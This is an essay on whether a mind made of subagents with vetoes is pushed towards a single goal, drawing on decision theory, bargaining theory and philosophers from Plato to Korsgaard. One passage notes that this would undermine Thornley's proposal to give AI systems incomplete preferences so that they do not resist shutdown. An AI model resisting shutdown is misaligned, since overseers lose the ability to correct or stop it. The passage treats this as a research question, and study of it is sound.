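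| Utility of each pizza | Cheese | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **For David** | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| **For John** | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Suppose they have mushroom, and someone offers to swap it for anchovy, and then the anchovy for pepperoni. John vetoes the first swap, so they are left with mushroom, although both would rather have pepperoni. No utility function describes these preferences. If a missing preference meant equal utility, mushroom and pepperoni would each have the same utility as anchovy, and therefore as each other, but both people prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

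Before any offers arrive, John and David can sign a contract in which John gives up his veto on swapping mushroom for anchovy and David gives up his on swapping anchovy for pepperoni. They can then get from mushroom to pepperoni through anchovy, and their joint ranking from best to worst is sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

The contract doesn't suit David if they often have anchovy and seldom have mushroom, because he keeps losing his favourite of the three and gets little in return. Wentworth and Lorell solve this with a lottery. When the two sign, a random draw decides whether each of them gives up his veto, with the odds set so that they get anchovy exactly as often as before. The contract then only replaces some mushroom pizzas with pepperoni, which both prefer.

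To see the size of the effect, suppose they start with cheese and get three offers, each equally likely to be any of the five pizzas. The table shows how often they finish with each of the three disputed pizzas. Their chances of finishing with cheese or with sausage stay the same throughout.

| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | David's average | John's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both keep their vetoes** | 10.4% | 23.2% | 16.8% | 3.02 | 3.02 |
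| **Each gives up one veto** | 5.6% | 29.6% | 15.2% | 3.06 | 3.10 |
| **John gives up his, David has a 7 in 9 chance of giving up his** | 5.6% | 28.0% | 16.8% | 3.07 | 3.07 |

With these offers the plain contract helps both, but it helps John more. The lottery divides the gain equally.

Wentworth and Lorell claim that a lottery of this kind is available whenever an agent prefers one option to another and can't compare a third with either. Without such a trio, the agent's options fall into groups that it can rank from best to worst, and numbering the groups gives a utility function. Only an agent with a single goal would therefore have nothing left to gain from such contracts. This would be a problem for the philosopher Elliott Thornley's proposal to leave deliberate gaps in AI systems' preferences so that they don't resist being shut down.

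They present the argument as a sketch and list several gaps. The members look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, so they never accept a worse pizza to swap it for a better one later. A pizza's value for trading can also change as time runs out or new information arrives, so the contract may have to set a policy instead of a fixed ranking. And if the two members disagree about which offers are likely, there may be no odds that both find attractive.

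The members also have to sign the contract before they know where they will start, just as Shepsle's senators choose rules without knowing which disputes will come up. If the members already have anchovy when they negotiate, David has no reason to sign, because with their vetoes in place they will never go back to mushroom.

### Looking ahead without a ranking

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) argues that an agent can have gaps in its preferences without passing up gains. It proposes that the agent compare whole plans, discard any plan that is worse than another available one, and choose freely among the rest. A committee that knows both offers are coming discards the plan of keeping mushroom, since pepperoni is better. It may then finish with either anchovy or pepperoni, still without ranking them. The paper proves that an agent following its version of this rule never ends up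 with something worse than it could have had, even under uncertainty.

A comment on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that this merely fills all the gaps in the agent's preferences at the start, when it picks its plan. The paper anticipates a similar objection with the example of a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off, we can predict where it will end up, but it was just as free to go the other way. I think the paper is right about the mule, since an agent doesn't come to prefer one of two permissible plans just by picking it.

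The rule is less reassuring for a committee. It allows the committee to stop at anchovy, because anchovy isn't worse than pepperoni for the committee as a whole. But John started with mushroom, which is worth 2 to him, and now has anchovy, which is worth 1. He could have prevented this by vetoing the first swap, so he needs some assurance that David will allow the second before he lets the first through.

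### Getting David to give up the anchovy

David's promise to accept pepperoni is hard to believe because, once they have anchovy, he gets 3 by refusing pepperoni and only 2 by accepting it. If the situation arises only once, John foresees that David would break the promise and vetoes the first swap, just as the part that wanted leisure refused to give up Sunday.

Now suppose that the same two offers come every week, that each week starts with mushroom, and that John will never again drop his veto if David breaks the deal. Keeping it gives David 2 a week. Breaking it gives him 3 this week and 1 in every later week, so keeping it pays if

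2 / (1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ / (1 − δ), which means δ ≥ 1/2.

John has no such temptation, because vetoing the first swap would leave him with 2 instead of 3. Deals about rare situations need more patience than deals about everyday ones. If the pair of offers comes up in only one week in four, David has less to lose in future, so his discount factor must be at least 4/5.

An outside enforcer could be effective even if there were only a single week. If a friend holds a deposit worth more than 1 to David and keeps it if David refuses the pepperoni, David does better to accept the pepperoni, however impatient he is. An enforcer inside a single agent would bring back Hobbes's problem of what restrains the enforcer.

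The agent could also modify itself so that no part of it can object when pepperoni replaces anchovy. The change then doesn't depend on David keeping a promise. Contracts, precommitment and self-modification have different effects, though Wentworth and Lorell mostly treat them as interchangeable. After self-modification, the agent permanently has one ranking. Under a self-enforcing deal, it acts as if it had one, but David still has his veto and may use it if he becomes impatient or pepperoni offers become rarer. The pull towards a single goal is therefore much stronger in an agent that can rewrite itself than in one whose parts can only make promises.

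Wentworth and Lorell also suggest that the parts may not have to agree. A designer, evolution or neural network training might fill in the agent's preferences beforehand. The result might look like a contract between the parts, but nothing guarantees that every part would have agreed to it.

### What the single goal would be

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, the economist John Harsanyi (1955) used four assumptions to prove a theorem about the form such a goal must take.

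1. Each member ranks gambles by expected utility.
2. So does the group as a whole.
3. All of them use the same probabilities.
4. If every member finds x at least as good as y, so does the group.

The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, which Diffractor, in *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)*, writes as

U = b + a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ,

where b is any number and none of the weights a₁ to aₙ is negative.

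The proof starts from the fourth assumption. If every member is indifferent between two gambles, the group must be too, so its utility can depend only on theirs. For each member and for the group, the utility of a coin toss between two outcomes is the average of the outcomes' utilities. Averaging the members' utilities must therefore also average the group's, and a weighted sum has this property.

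Suppose David's weight is w and John's is 1 − w. Mushroom is then worth 2 − w to the pair, pepperoni 3 − w, and anchovy 1 + 2w. If w is between one third and two thirds, they rank pepperoni first, anchovy second and mushroom third, as under the contract. If w is above two thirds, they rank these three pizzas as David does, and if it is below one third, as John does.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* explains that Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights, on the grounds that someone with an equal chance of being any member of society would want to maximise average utility. This argument is hard to apply to the translator, because wishes, such as those to finish a book and to see friends, can't imagine being one another.

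The theorem also doesn't show that a committee with vetoes has to merge, because its second assumption already gives the group complete preferences, which the committee lacks. Harsanyi describes what the members will become if they merge, and Wentworth and Lorell give them a reason to do it.

The third assumption fails if the parts of an agent disagree about what will happen. Suppose a publisher offers the translator a second book. Work wants to accept because it is sure the project will go ahead. Leisure wants to accept because it is sure the publisher will cancel and pay her for a free month. They agree only because at least one of them is wrong, and she might do better to decline. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) restates the known result that a group required to respect every unanimous preference can give all its members positive weight only if they have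 the same beliefs. Members who are less certain are easier to combine. If work puts the chance that the project goes ahead between 40 and 70 per cent, and leisure puts it between 60 and 90, the group can give weight to both under the paper's result, as long as its own estimates stay between 60 and 70.

The same paper considers a second kind of unanimity, under which the group shouldn't find x at least as good as y if no member does. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) applies this condition to gambles with known probabilities. If members can compare everything, the condition adds almost nothing to Harsanyi's fourth assumption. It matters when members have gaps in their preferences, because a member who doesn't find x at least as good as y may just be unable to compare them.

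### Testing whether a group has one goal

A group may also act as if it had a single goal even if no one designed it to. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) counts a group as one agent to the extent that someone who models it as rationally pursuing a goal can predict what it does, including what it will do when circumstances change.

Jørgensen and colleagues give an example from machine learning of a whole with a goal that none of its parts has. One component (the actor) chooses actions, and another (the critic) predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor's goal is to get high predictions and the critic's is to make accurate ones, so neither directly pursues the reward. They prove that the pair can nonetheless be modelled as one agent that maximises the reward.

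They also simulated five countries with a total of 1,000 citizens, who voted on how much their country should pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent with one utility function. The alternative was to predict that pollution levels would stay the same.

The single-agent model reduced the prediction error by 88.6 per cent under median voting, where the middle vote wins. It reduced the error by 95 per cent under a scheme that charges voters for the effect of their votes on others, so that voting honestly is their best strategy. The model did 9.3 per cent worse than predicting no change when a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country.

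So some voting rules can bring a group close to having one goal without any dictator, while a rule that allows a different dictator each time can prevent this. The countries had an easy task, since each chose a single number and median voting works well in one dimension. Jørgensen and colleagues didn't test vetoes and describe the simulation as a proof of concept.

### Multiplying instead of adding

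Maximising a weighted sum can leave one part of an agent with nothing. Suppose the translator has ten free evenings a month, each worth 3 if spent on work and 2 if spent on leisure. The sum is largest if she spends all ten on work. If she changes the weights so that an evening is worth the same either way, every division gives the same sum, including ten to none, so no weights make an even split better than every other division.

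In *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*, Garrabrant (2022) favours multiplying the parts' gains. If work gets x evenings, the product is 3x × 2(10 − x), which is largest when x is 5. The answer stays the same if leisure's numbers all become a hundred times larger, because every product grows by the same factor. Multiplying therefore avoids the exchange rate between work and leisure that adding requires, which Garrabrant admits to having no idea how to find. The method extends John Nash's bargaining solution to many parties with different weights.

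It does need a zero point from which to measure each part's gains. This could be what each part gets when they fail to agree. If work would then take four evenings and leisure none, the product becomes 3(x − 4) × 2(10 − x), which is largest when work gets seven evenings. Work therefore has a reason to make disagreement look worse for leisure than for itself, like the school superintendent who gained from a low fallback.

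The case against adding up the parts' benefits is also weaker than it looks in the example. A tenth evening at the desk probably does less for work than the first. If each part's benefit grows with the square root of its evenings and the weights are equal, the sum is also largest at five evenings each.

The two methods differ more when the parts can't share something. Suppose a free Saturday is worth 1 to whichever of work and leisure gets it and 0 to the other. If either gets it for certain, the product is 0. A coin toss gives each an expected 1/2, so the product is 1/4. An agent that multiplies therefore prefers the toss to either of its possible results, which an expected utility maximiser never does. It violates the axiom of independence, which says that an agent that prefers x to y must also prefer a given chance of x to the same chance of y, as long as the rest of the gamble is the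 same.

Such an agent has to treat the first toss as final, because if work loses, the agent could make the same argument for tossing again. That is a commitment like David's. Suppose a part that loses can seize the Saturday anyway, but after that neither part gets anything from any later Saturday. The loser keeps to the result only if its discount factor is at least 2/3. Taking turns is slightly easier to enforce. A discount factor of 0.62 is enough, because the part that gives way is certain to get the next Saturday.

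### When simplicity is one aim among several

Ngo's *Coalitional agency* draws on Garrabrant's rejection of independence and treats the pull towards a single goal as something an agent's parts can bargain over. An agent's goals have to change as it learns, because its concepts change. Ngo's example is a medieval believer whose highest goal is to get his soul into heaven, but who then concludes that souls don't exist. He can drop the goal or adapt it, perhaps into a wish to avoid torture while he is alive.

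Ngo supposes that an agent's desire for simpler, more systematic goals has to bargain with the goals it would replace. A single simple goal wins only in the extreme case where that desire has overwhelming bargaining power. Otherwise, older and less sophisticated goals may keep some influence because they gained it early, as childhood goals do in many adults. Honouring them may also take little effort as the agent becomes more capable.

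This picture requires subagents that can recognise a threat to themselves and respond to it. Ngo finds that plausible for something as broad as a worldview but less so for smaller parts. A craving for company, for example, probably can't do it. Ngo also worries that such an agent would decay as organisations do when too many people have a say in every decision. One remedy is to divide responsibilities clearly among the parts. Another is to reorganise the parts from time to time, but they may not trust whoever does the reorganising. Ngo describes the picture as speculative, and unlike Harsanyi's theorem, it makes no precise prediction about what the agent will do.

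### The price of a veto

In the pizza example, David and John each lose about 0.05 out of an average of 3.02, or less than 2 per cent, by keeping the vetoes. The loss is larger when the parts often have to pass through something one of them dislikes to reach something they all want, and vetoes can deadlock them altogether.

In return, John never finishes with a pizza he likes less than the one he had, which can happen under the contract. Suppose they have mushroom, someone offers anchovy, and a pepperoni offer will follow with probability r. If John lets the first swap through, he gets 3 with probability r and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 2r. That beats the 2 he already has only if r is above one half. If he believes r is 60 per cent and it is really 20, he expects 2.2 but gets 1.4 on average. With his veto he can stop once he notices the mistake, but after self-modification no part of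 the agent will object.

The translator's health subagent faces a similar choice about late nights. Suppose work offers it two long mornings in bed each week if it stops vetoing late evenings. Health thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that it would gain 1 a week from the deal, and a 20 per cent chance that she would sleep worse than expected and it would lose 6 a week. Over 50 weeks, giving up the veto for good has an expected value to health of 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 300, or −20. If health can take the veto back after one bad week, the expected value is 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 6, or about 39.

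Health should therefore accept the deal only if it can withdraw. But health could then threaten to withdraw in the last week before the deadline and demand a third morning. To limit this, they could let health take the veto back only after two nights of less than six hours' sleep, which she can check against the clock. Work could then keep its late evenings only by letting her get enough sleep.

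## Whether the parts of a mind can fill political roles

The translator's health subagent can take back its veto after two short nights only if something in her registers those nights and reacts to them. Political theorists designed vetoes, penalties and offices for people, and a need for sleep is much simpler than a person. In the *Republic*, written in the fourth century BC, Plato gave the parts of the soul political roles, and philosophers still disagree about whether his comparison explains anything.

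### The city and the soul

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard (1999) sets out Plato's comparison between the city and the soul in *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant*. Plato's ideal city has rulers who make the laws, auxiliaries who enforce them and fight its enemies, and farmers, craftsmen and merchants who supply what it needs. In the soul, reason corresponds to the rulers, spirit (the source of anger and indignation) to the auxiliaries, and appetite to everyone else. A city or a person is just when each part does its own work and leaves the others to do theirs.

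Plato's Socrates argues from inner conflict that the soul has parts. A thirsty man may refuse a drink because he judges that it would harm him. One thing can't be willing to do opposites in the same respect at the same time, so one part of him must want the drink while another forbids it. This argument requires the two attitudes to be simultaneous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Ethics and Politics in The Republic* points out that a single soul could have opposing attitudes in rapid succession, which is how Hobbes explained inner conflict. The translator's wavering at six o'clock is therefore weak evidence that she has parts.

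Socrates also argues that a gang of thieves who cheated one another could never carry out a robbery, and that injustice disables a single person in the same way. This is close to Hobbes's reply to the Fool, but Plato doesn't rely on the parts to restrain one another. Reason rules because it knows what is good for each part and for the whole, and in a moderate person the other parts agree that it should rule.

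It is unclear how real this agreement is. *Bernard Williams on "The analogy of city and soul in the Republic"*, a set of University of Vermont lecture notes on the philosopher's essay, raises the problem for the city. If the rulers have to control the workers' desires, the workers would presumably act on them given the chance. The notes mention a possible answer, that good rulers partly change what the workers want.

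### Smaller people inside a person

Kamtekar (2006), in *Speaking with the Same Voice as Reason*, quotes a well-known objection from the philosopher Julia Annas. Plato introduced the parts to explain a person's behaviour, but he describes them as having desires, conflicts and agreements of their own, which are what he set out to explain. If the translator eats because her appetite decided to eat, the appetite's decision still needs explaining. Giving the appetite its own smaller reason and appetite would only repeat the problem.

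In the 1970s the philosopher Daniel Dennett replied to objections of this kind by arguing that explaining an agent by smaller agents makes progress as long as each can do less than the whole. For example, the translator's tiredness builds up while she is awake and fades while she sleeps. This helps explain why she keeps regular hours, although tiredness can't plan, bargain or read a clock.

Scholars disagree about how simple the parts of the soul are in Plato. Price, in *Are Plato's Soul-Parts Psychological Subjects?*, contrasts a strong reading, on which the parts are little subjects much like us, with a weak one, on which they are aspects of a person. Bobonich, in *Agency in Plato's Republic*, argues that appetite can work out the means to its ends, while others deny that arguments about what is best for appetite could persuade it. Kamtekar suggests that Plato describes the parts as people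 because this helps readers change themselves. The translator might likewise find it useful to think of her wishes as quarrelsome colleagues, but they can check one another only if they actually affect what she does.

How capable a part must be depends on its role. Suppose work gains 2 from a late night and loses 3 the next day because she is too tired to translate. Work has to foresee the loss to stop, but tiredness can punish it without foreseeing anything. Unlike the guards in Hurwicz's circle, tiredness needs no guard to make it act, and work can't bribe it with a free Friday. So a very simple part can be a more reliable enforcer than a clever one. But tiredness would make a poor judge, because she will be just as tired if she stayed up with a sick friend, and it will spoil leisure's evening along with work's morning.

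### Two pictures of a decision

Korsgaard contrasts two ways of understanding inner conflict. In what she calls the combat model, reason and passion are forces, and a person does whatever the stronger one pushes her to do. Korsgaard objects that this leaves no clear difference between an action and a blush or a twitch. We could add a person who chooses between reason and passion, but then we would need to know who this person is and on what principle she chooses.

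In the constitutional model, which Korsgaard finds in Plato and Kant, appetite makes a proposal, reason decides whether to act on it, and spirit carries out the decision. This happens even without conflict, because a thirsty person who drinks has in effect said yes to her thirst. The procedure makes the act hers. Similarly, a Spartan's attack on an Athenian is an act of war by Sparta only if he is a soldier acting under the direction of Sparta's rulers.

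Korsgaard adds that a procedure's results have authority even when they are bad. A jury's acquittal stands even if new evidence later shows that the defendant was guilty. People who set aside their procedures whenever they disliked the result would have no way of acting together. This argument gives the translator a reason to respect a timetable that has produced a dull Thursday. It gives her leisure subagent much less reason, since that subagent might do better by breaking the timetable once and relying on the other subagents to keep following it.

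### Whether the constitution needs a ruler

In *Kant and the Constitutional Model*, a section of *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard considers who rules. Suppose a hundred people want to form a state. Ninety-eight want majority rule and two want Solomon in charge. The ninety-eight can't settle the matter by outvoting the two, because the dispute is about whether a majority should rule. Kant's solution, as she explains it, is a constitution that divides the work of government among separate offices. Officials then act as delegates under the law, and nobody has to own the sovereign power.

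She draws the same conclusion about a person, who identifies with their constitution as a whole. Reason may decide what the person does only because the constitution gives it that job. If one part simply dominated the others, the result would be a poor substitute for unity.

In Korsgaard's model, reason gives the final answer to every proposal, so the agent has a final decision-maker. But the agent doesn't need a ruling goal, because reason tests whether she could make it a law for herself to do a given act for a given purpose, and that test doesn't rank every possible outcome.

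Hobbes would ask what stops reason from abusing its office. Korsgaard answers that when parts take over one another's offices, the person fails as an agent, much as a building with no roof fails as a house. This explains what a constitution does for the agent, but it doesn't supply a penalty for the part that breaks it. A work subagent that has taken over the translator's timetable may not care whether she is a defective agent, as long as she keeps working. Each part's reasons to keep the constitution must therefore come from elsewhere.

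*Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency*, a review of Korsgaard's book, questions how much unity an agent needs. In one of Korsgaard's examples, a student called Jeremy sits down to study, goes out for some air, enters a shop to look at a book, and leaves with a friend for a beer before finding it. The noise in the bar gives him a headache, so he goes home without his beer and can't study. Korsgaard thinks he fails as an agent because each impulse undoes the one before. The review argues that he has perfectly followed a single rule, to act on his strongest desire. It adds that a conscientious person could have had the same evening if the book had been a rare present for his father and the friend someone he loved.

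The review also points out that republics separate their powers on purpose, so this kind of disunity is not a defect. The parts of a composite agent can therefore disagree while the agent still acts as one, provided that some procedure settles what it does.

### Parts that last

A part of a mind can join a self-enforcing agreement only if it will still exist when the other parts respond to a breach. The best-known economic model of a divided mind does not meet this condition. In *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, Shefrin and Thaler (1977) proposed modelling a person as an organisation. In the published version, Thaler and Shefrin (1981) describe a farsighted planner and a short-sighted doer, whose conflict resembles that between a firm's owners and managers. Shefrin (2025) calls this the first formal economic model with two decision-making systems.

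The doer cares only about the present, so its discount factor is zero. In the repeated game between work and leisure, each player needed a discount factor of at least 1/2 to keep to the plan, so no threat about next week could influence the doer. The planner therefore has to change what the doer faces now. A pension scheme can do this by taking money out of a salary before the doer can spend it. The planner also can't dismiss the doer, as an owner could dismiss a bad manager. The model describes one part ruling the other, as in Elster's account of a divided individual, and offers little support for mutual checks.

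The translator's wishes probably last longer than a doer does. Her craving for company fades after a dinner with friends, but it returns, and it may return sooner if she has ignored it for two weeks. An agreement is possible as long as how she treats a wish now affects how strong it is later. In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, Korsgaard doubts that a purely present self makes sense for an agent, because even a trivial action takes time and commits the agent to a future in which she finishes it.

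### Parts with interests of their own

Checks also require parts whose interests differ. Brain scans give conflicting evidence on whether the planner and the doer are separate parts. In 2004 Samuel McClure and colleagues scanned people who were choosing between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones. Some brain regions were more active when one payment was immediate, while others were about equally active whatever the delay. The researchers took this as evidence of two systems, one of them impatient. But in 2007 Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher found that activity in several of the supposedly impatient regions also followed the value people placed on delayed payments. If these regions register a single overall value, the planner and doer may be two ways of describing one ranking that changes with time, as in Ainslie's account of successive selves.

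The clearest evidence of separate parts comes from people in whom surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. Korsgaard describes how the halves can work separately in certain experiments, when each seems unaware of what the other is doing. Outside the laboratory these people usually behave normally. If the left half turns the neck to look at something, the right half feels the tug and looks too. But each half can perform most of the same functions as the other, and neither specialises in ambition or friendship. Unlike the translator's wishes, the halves are clearly separate, but their interests are not very different.

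A part can also lose its independent interest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, when spirit completely rules someone's soul in Plato's account, his reason comes to think that what is good for him is whatever is honourable. His reason still examines each proposal but judges it by spirit's standard, so it can't serve as an independent check on his pride.

### Something to withhold

The parts of a mind seem to have plenty of ways to obstruct one another. In Korsgaard's constitutional model, nothing happens if appetite proposes nothing or spirit won't carry out a decision. If the two halves of a brain sent contradictory orders to the limbs, neither half would get what it wanted.

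Obstruction is harder to aim at the side that broke the agreement when both sides belong to one mind. A union can strike against one employer, but if the translator becomes listless because work has left her no time for friends, she may lose interest in seeing them as well as in her book. The threat of listlessness best deters overwork if it affects her translating before it affects her social life.

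### What one part can see of another

Even when parts share a memory, they may not know one another's needs. In *The Brain as a Hierarchical Organization*, the economists Brocas and Carrillo (2008) model a brain in which one system has to act on information that another holds. Suppose the translator's planning system can't tell how much a dinner invitation matters. An important dinner is worth 5 to leisure and an ordinary one is worth 2. If leisure only has to report that a dinner is important, it will do so every time.

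The planner can solve this by requiring an extra hour of work on the day of any dinner, which reduces leisure's payoff by 3. Leisure then gains 2 from an important dinner and loses 1 from an ordinary one, so it asks only for the important ones, and the planner doesn't have to check whether it is telling the truth. Brocas and Carrillo derive a rule of this kind, stated in a 2006 version of their paper as "work more today if you want to consume more today". If the problem is instead that one system finds some rewards too enticing, the best rule is a limit on consumption.

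A limit is also useful in a related problem. Alonso, Brocas and Carrillo (2014), in *Resource Allocation in the Brain*, study a coordinator that divides scarce resources among systems, each of which knows how much it needs for its own task. The best arrangement caps what each system can have. The translator could cap work at ten evening hours a week, and an eleventh hour would be a breach even if the page was difficult.

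These economists base their assumptions on findings from neuroscience, but they derive the rules by working out what would work best under those assumptions, not by observing a brain that follows them. In both models, one system can impose a rule on the others. If health and leisure had to enforce the ten-hour cap on work themselves, they would also need a penalty for exceeding it.

### A standard that a craving can follow

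Citizens can compare what a ruler does with a written rule, but it is less clear that an appetite can. Plato describes moderation as a belief, shared by all three parts of the soul, about which part should rule. This assumes that appetite can have such a belief. In another passage, he compares reason calling back an angry man's spirit to a shepherd calling back his dog. This assumes less, because a dog can learn to stay inside a boundary without knowing why it is there.

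The translator could train her wishes in a similar way. If she always closes her laptop when an alarm rings at ten, she may start to feel sleepy at the sound, and any restlessness she feels at her desk after the alarm could serve as health's objection. This works even for parts that couldn't follow an argument about reasonable hours. But a part that responds only to the alarm won't object when she works on her manuscript on her phone in bed, so some part of her still has to understand what the rule is for.

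### One body and no way out

Unlike citizens, the parts of a mind must share one body. Korsgaard argues that this forces them to unite. People who live in the same territory urgently need a common way to make decisions, and parts that share only one pair of hands need it even more.

Fearon's formula for accepting elections shows why agreements are easier to enforce between parts that share a body, because the more a fight would destroy, the less often a party needs to get its way to accept an agreement. Suppose the translator's work subagent would win a fight with probability 0.8, but she would spend the whole evening arguing with herself, destroying nine-tenths of what the parts want. Work would then accept getting its way 8 per cent of the time. By the same formula, a subagent with a 0.2 chance of winning would accept 2 per cent. When conflict is this destructive, very unequal arrangements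 can be as stable as fair ones.

A shared body also makes punishment more awkward, since illness or exhaustion harms the part that inflicts it as well as the offender.

Subagents' inability to leave also has mixed effects. Citizens may emigrate and business partners may retire, but the translator's work and leisure subagents can expect to meet again next week. This raises the discount factor, which partly measures the chance of another round. But the subagents also have fewer ways to punish each other. In Telser's agreements, the injured party punishes a violation by ending the relationship, and Hobbes's allies would expel a known promise-breaker. Leisure can't leave the translator, and the other subagents can't expel work, so they can only punish it by making the relationship worse.

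### Merging, copying and editing

Parts of a mind can merge, just as states can, for example when a committee's members trade away their vetoes. After merging, two parts can no longer cheat each other, but they also cannot object on their own behalf.

Copying would cause problems that no state has had to solve for its citizens. Korsgaard discusses Thomas Nagel's idea of people whom a machine replicates in new matter every year. She counts each series of replicas as one person, because it could carry out plans and keep up friendships. Copying the whole agent in this way would preserve the balance among its parts, but copying only one part would not. If work, health and leisure have a vote each and work makes two copies of itself, it has three votes out of five and can win every time. If decisions must be unanimous, work gains nothing from the copies, because they would veto only what it would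 have vetoed anyway. An agent whose parts can multiply should therefore give votes to aims, however many copies pursue each one, or rely on vetoes.

Editing is a greater danger to self-enforcement. People experience a slow version of it when their values change. The review of Korsgaard's book retells Derek Parfit's story of a young Russian nobleman who intends to give his inheritance to the peasants but expects to become more conservative. He signs a contract that only his wife can revoke and makes her promise not to, even if he later asks. Korsgaard thinks he is at war with himself because he treats his future reasons as obstacles. The reviewer replies that even a virtuous person would have to plan against her later self if she had good evidence that she was about to become much worse.

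The nobleman can at least see the change coming and prepare for it. If the translator's work subagent could edit leisure directly, it could remove leisure's dislike of missed evenings. Leisure would have no reason to punish the breach, and would afterwards sincerely report that nothing was wrong. Editing could also help the parts keep an agreement if they used it to install a penalty as dependable as tiredness, but they would have to do so together and then give up the power to remove it.

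### When the parts make one agent

Korsgaard compares a person to a state rather than a nation. A nation is a group with a shared history, and it becomes a state by adopting a way to settle conflicts and make plans. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit give a more detailed test, in which an agent represents how things are, has goals, and acts to bring the world into line with those goals. A small robot that finds fallen cylinders and sets them upright can pass. So can a group of people, if its judgments and goals are consistent enough to guide what it does.

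Voting may not produce that consistency. Suppose a publisher offers the translator another book, and she will accept if she can meet the deadline and the pay is good enough. She considers the offer on three days, with a different subagent dominant each day, and writes down what she thinks each time.

| | Deadline possible? | Pay good enough? | Accept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Work** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
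| **Health** | No | Yes | No |
| **Leisure** | Yes | No | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

Her answers on each day are consistent, but the majority answers are inconsistent because both of her conditions hold by majority vote and yet she turns the book down. Unlike the cycle over her Saturday plans, this is a conflict among judgments, and it can arise with a single yes-or-no decision.

List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem goes beyond majority voting. When questions depend on one another in this way, no procedure can at once accept every consistent set of individual answers, give every member equal influence, apply the same rule to every question, and always produce complete and consistent answers. One solution is to treat the questions differently. The translator can put the deadline and the pay to a vote and base her decision on the results. She then takes the book, although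 two of the three subagents were against it. List and Pettit conclude that a group agent's view on a question need not match the view of most of its members.

An agent that works this way has to remember its earlier answers and notice when a new one contradicts them. The translator can do much of this with a notebook, and checking it requires no preference about which books she translates. But someone still has to decide which questions come first, and that decision can change the outcome. If she had voted directly on whether to accept, she would have refused.

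Consistency also doesn't guarantee cooperation. To finish the book she has accepted, the translator needs the cooperation of a health subagent that thought the deadline was impossible and a leisure subagent that thought the pay was too low, and either of them can make her late.
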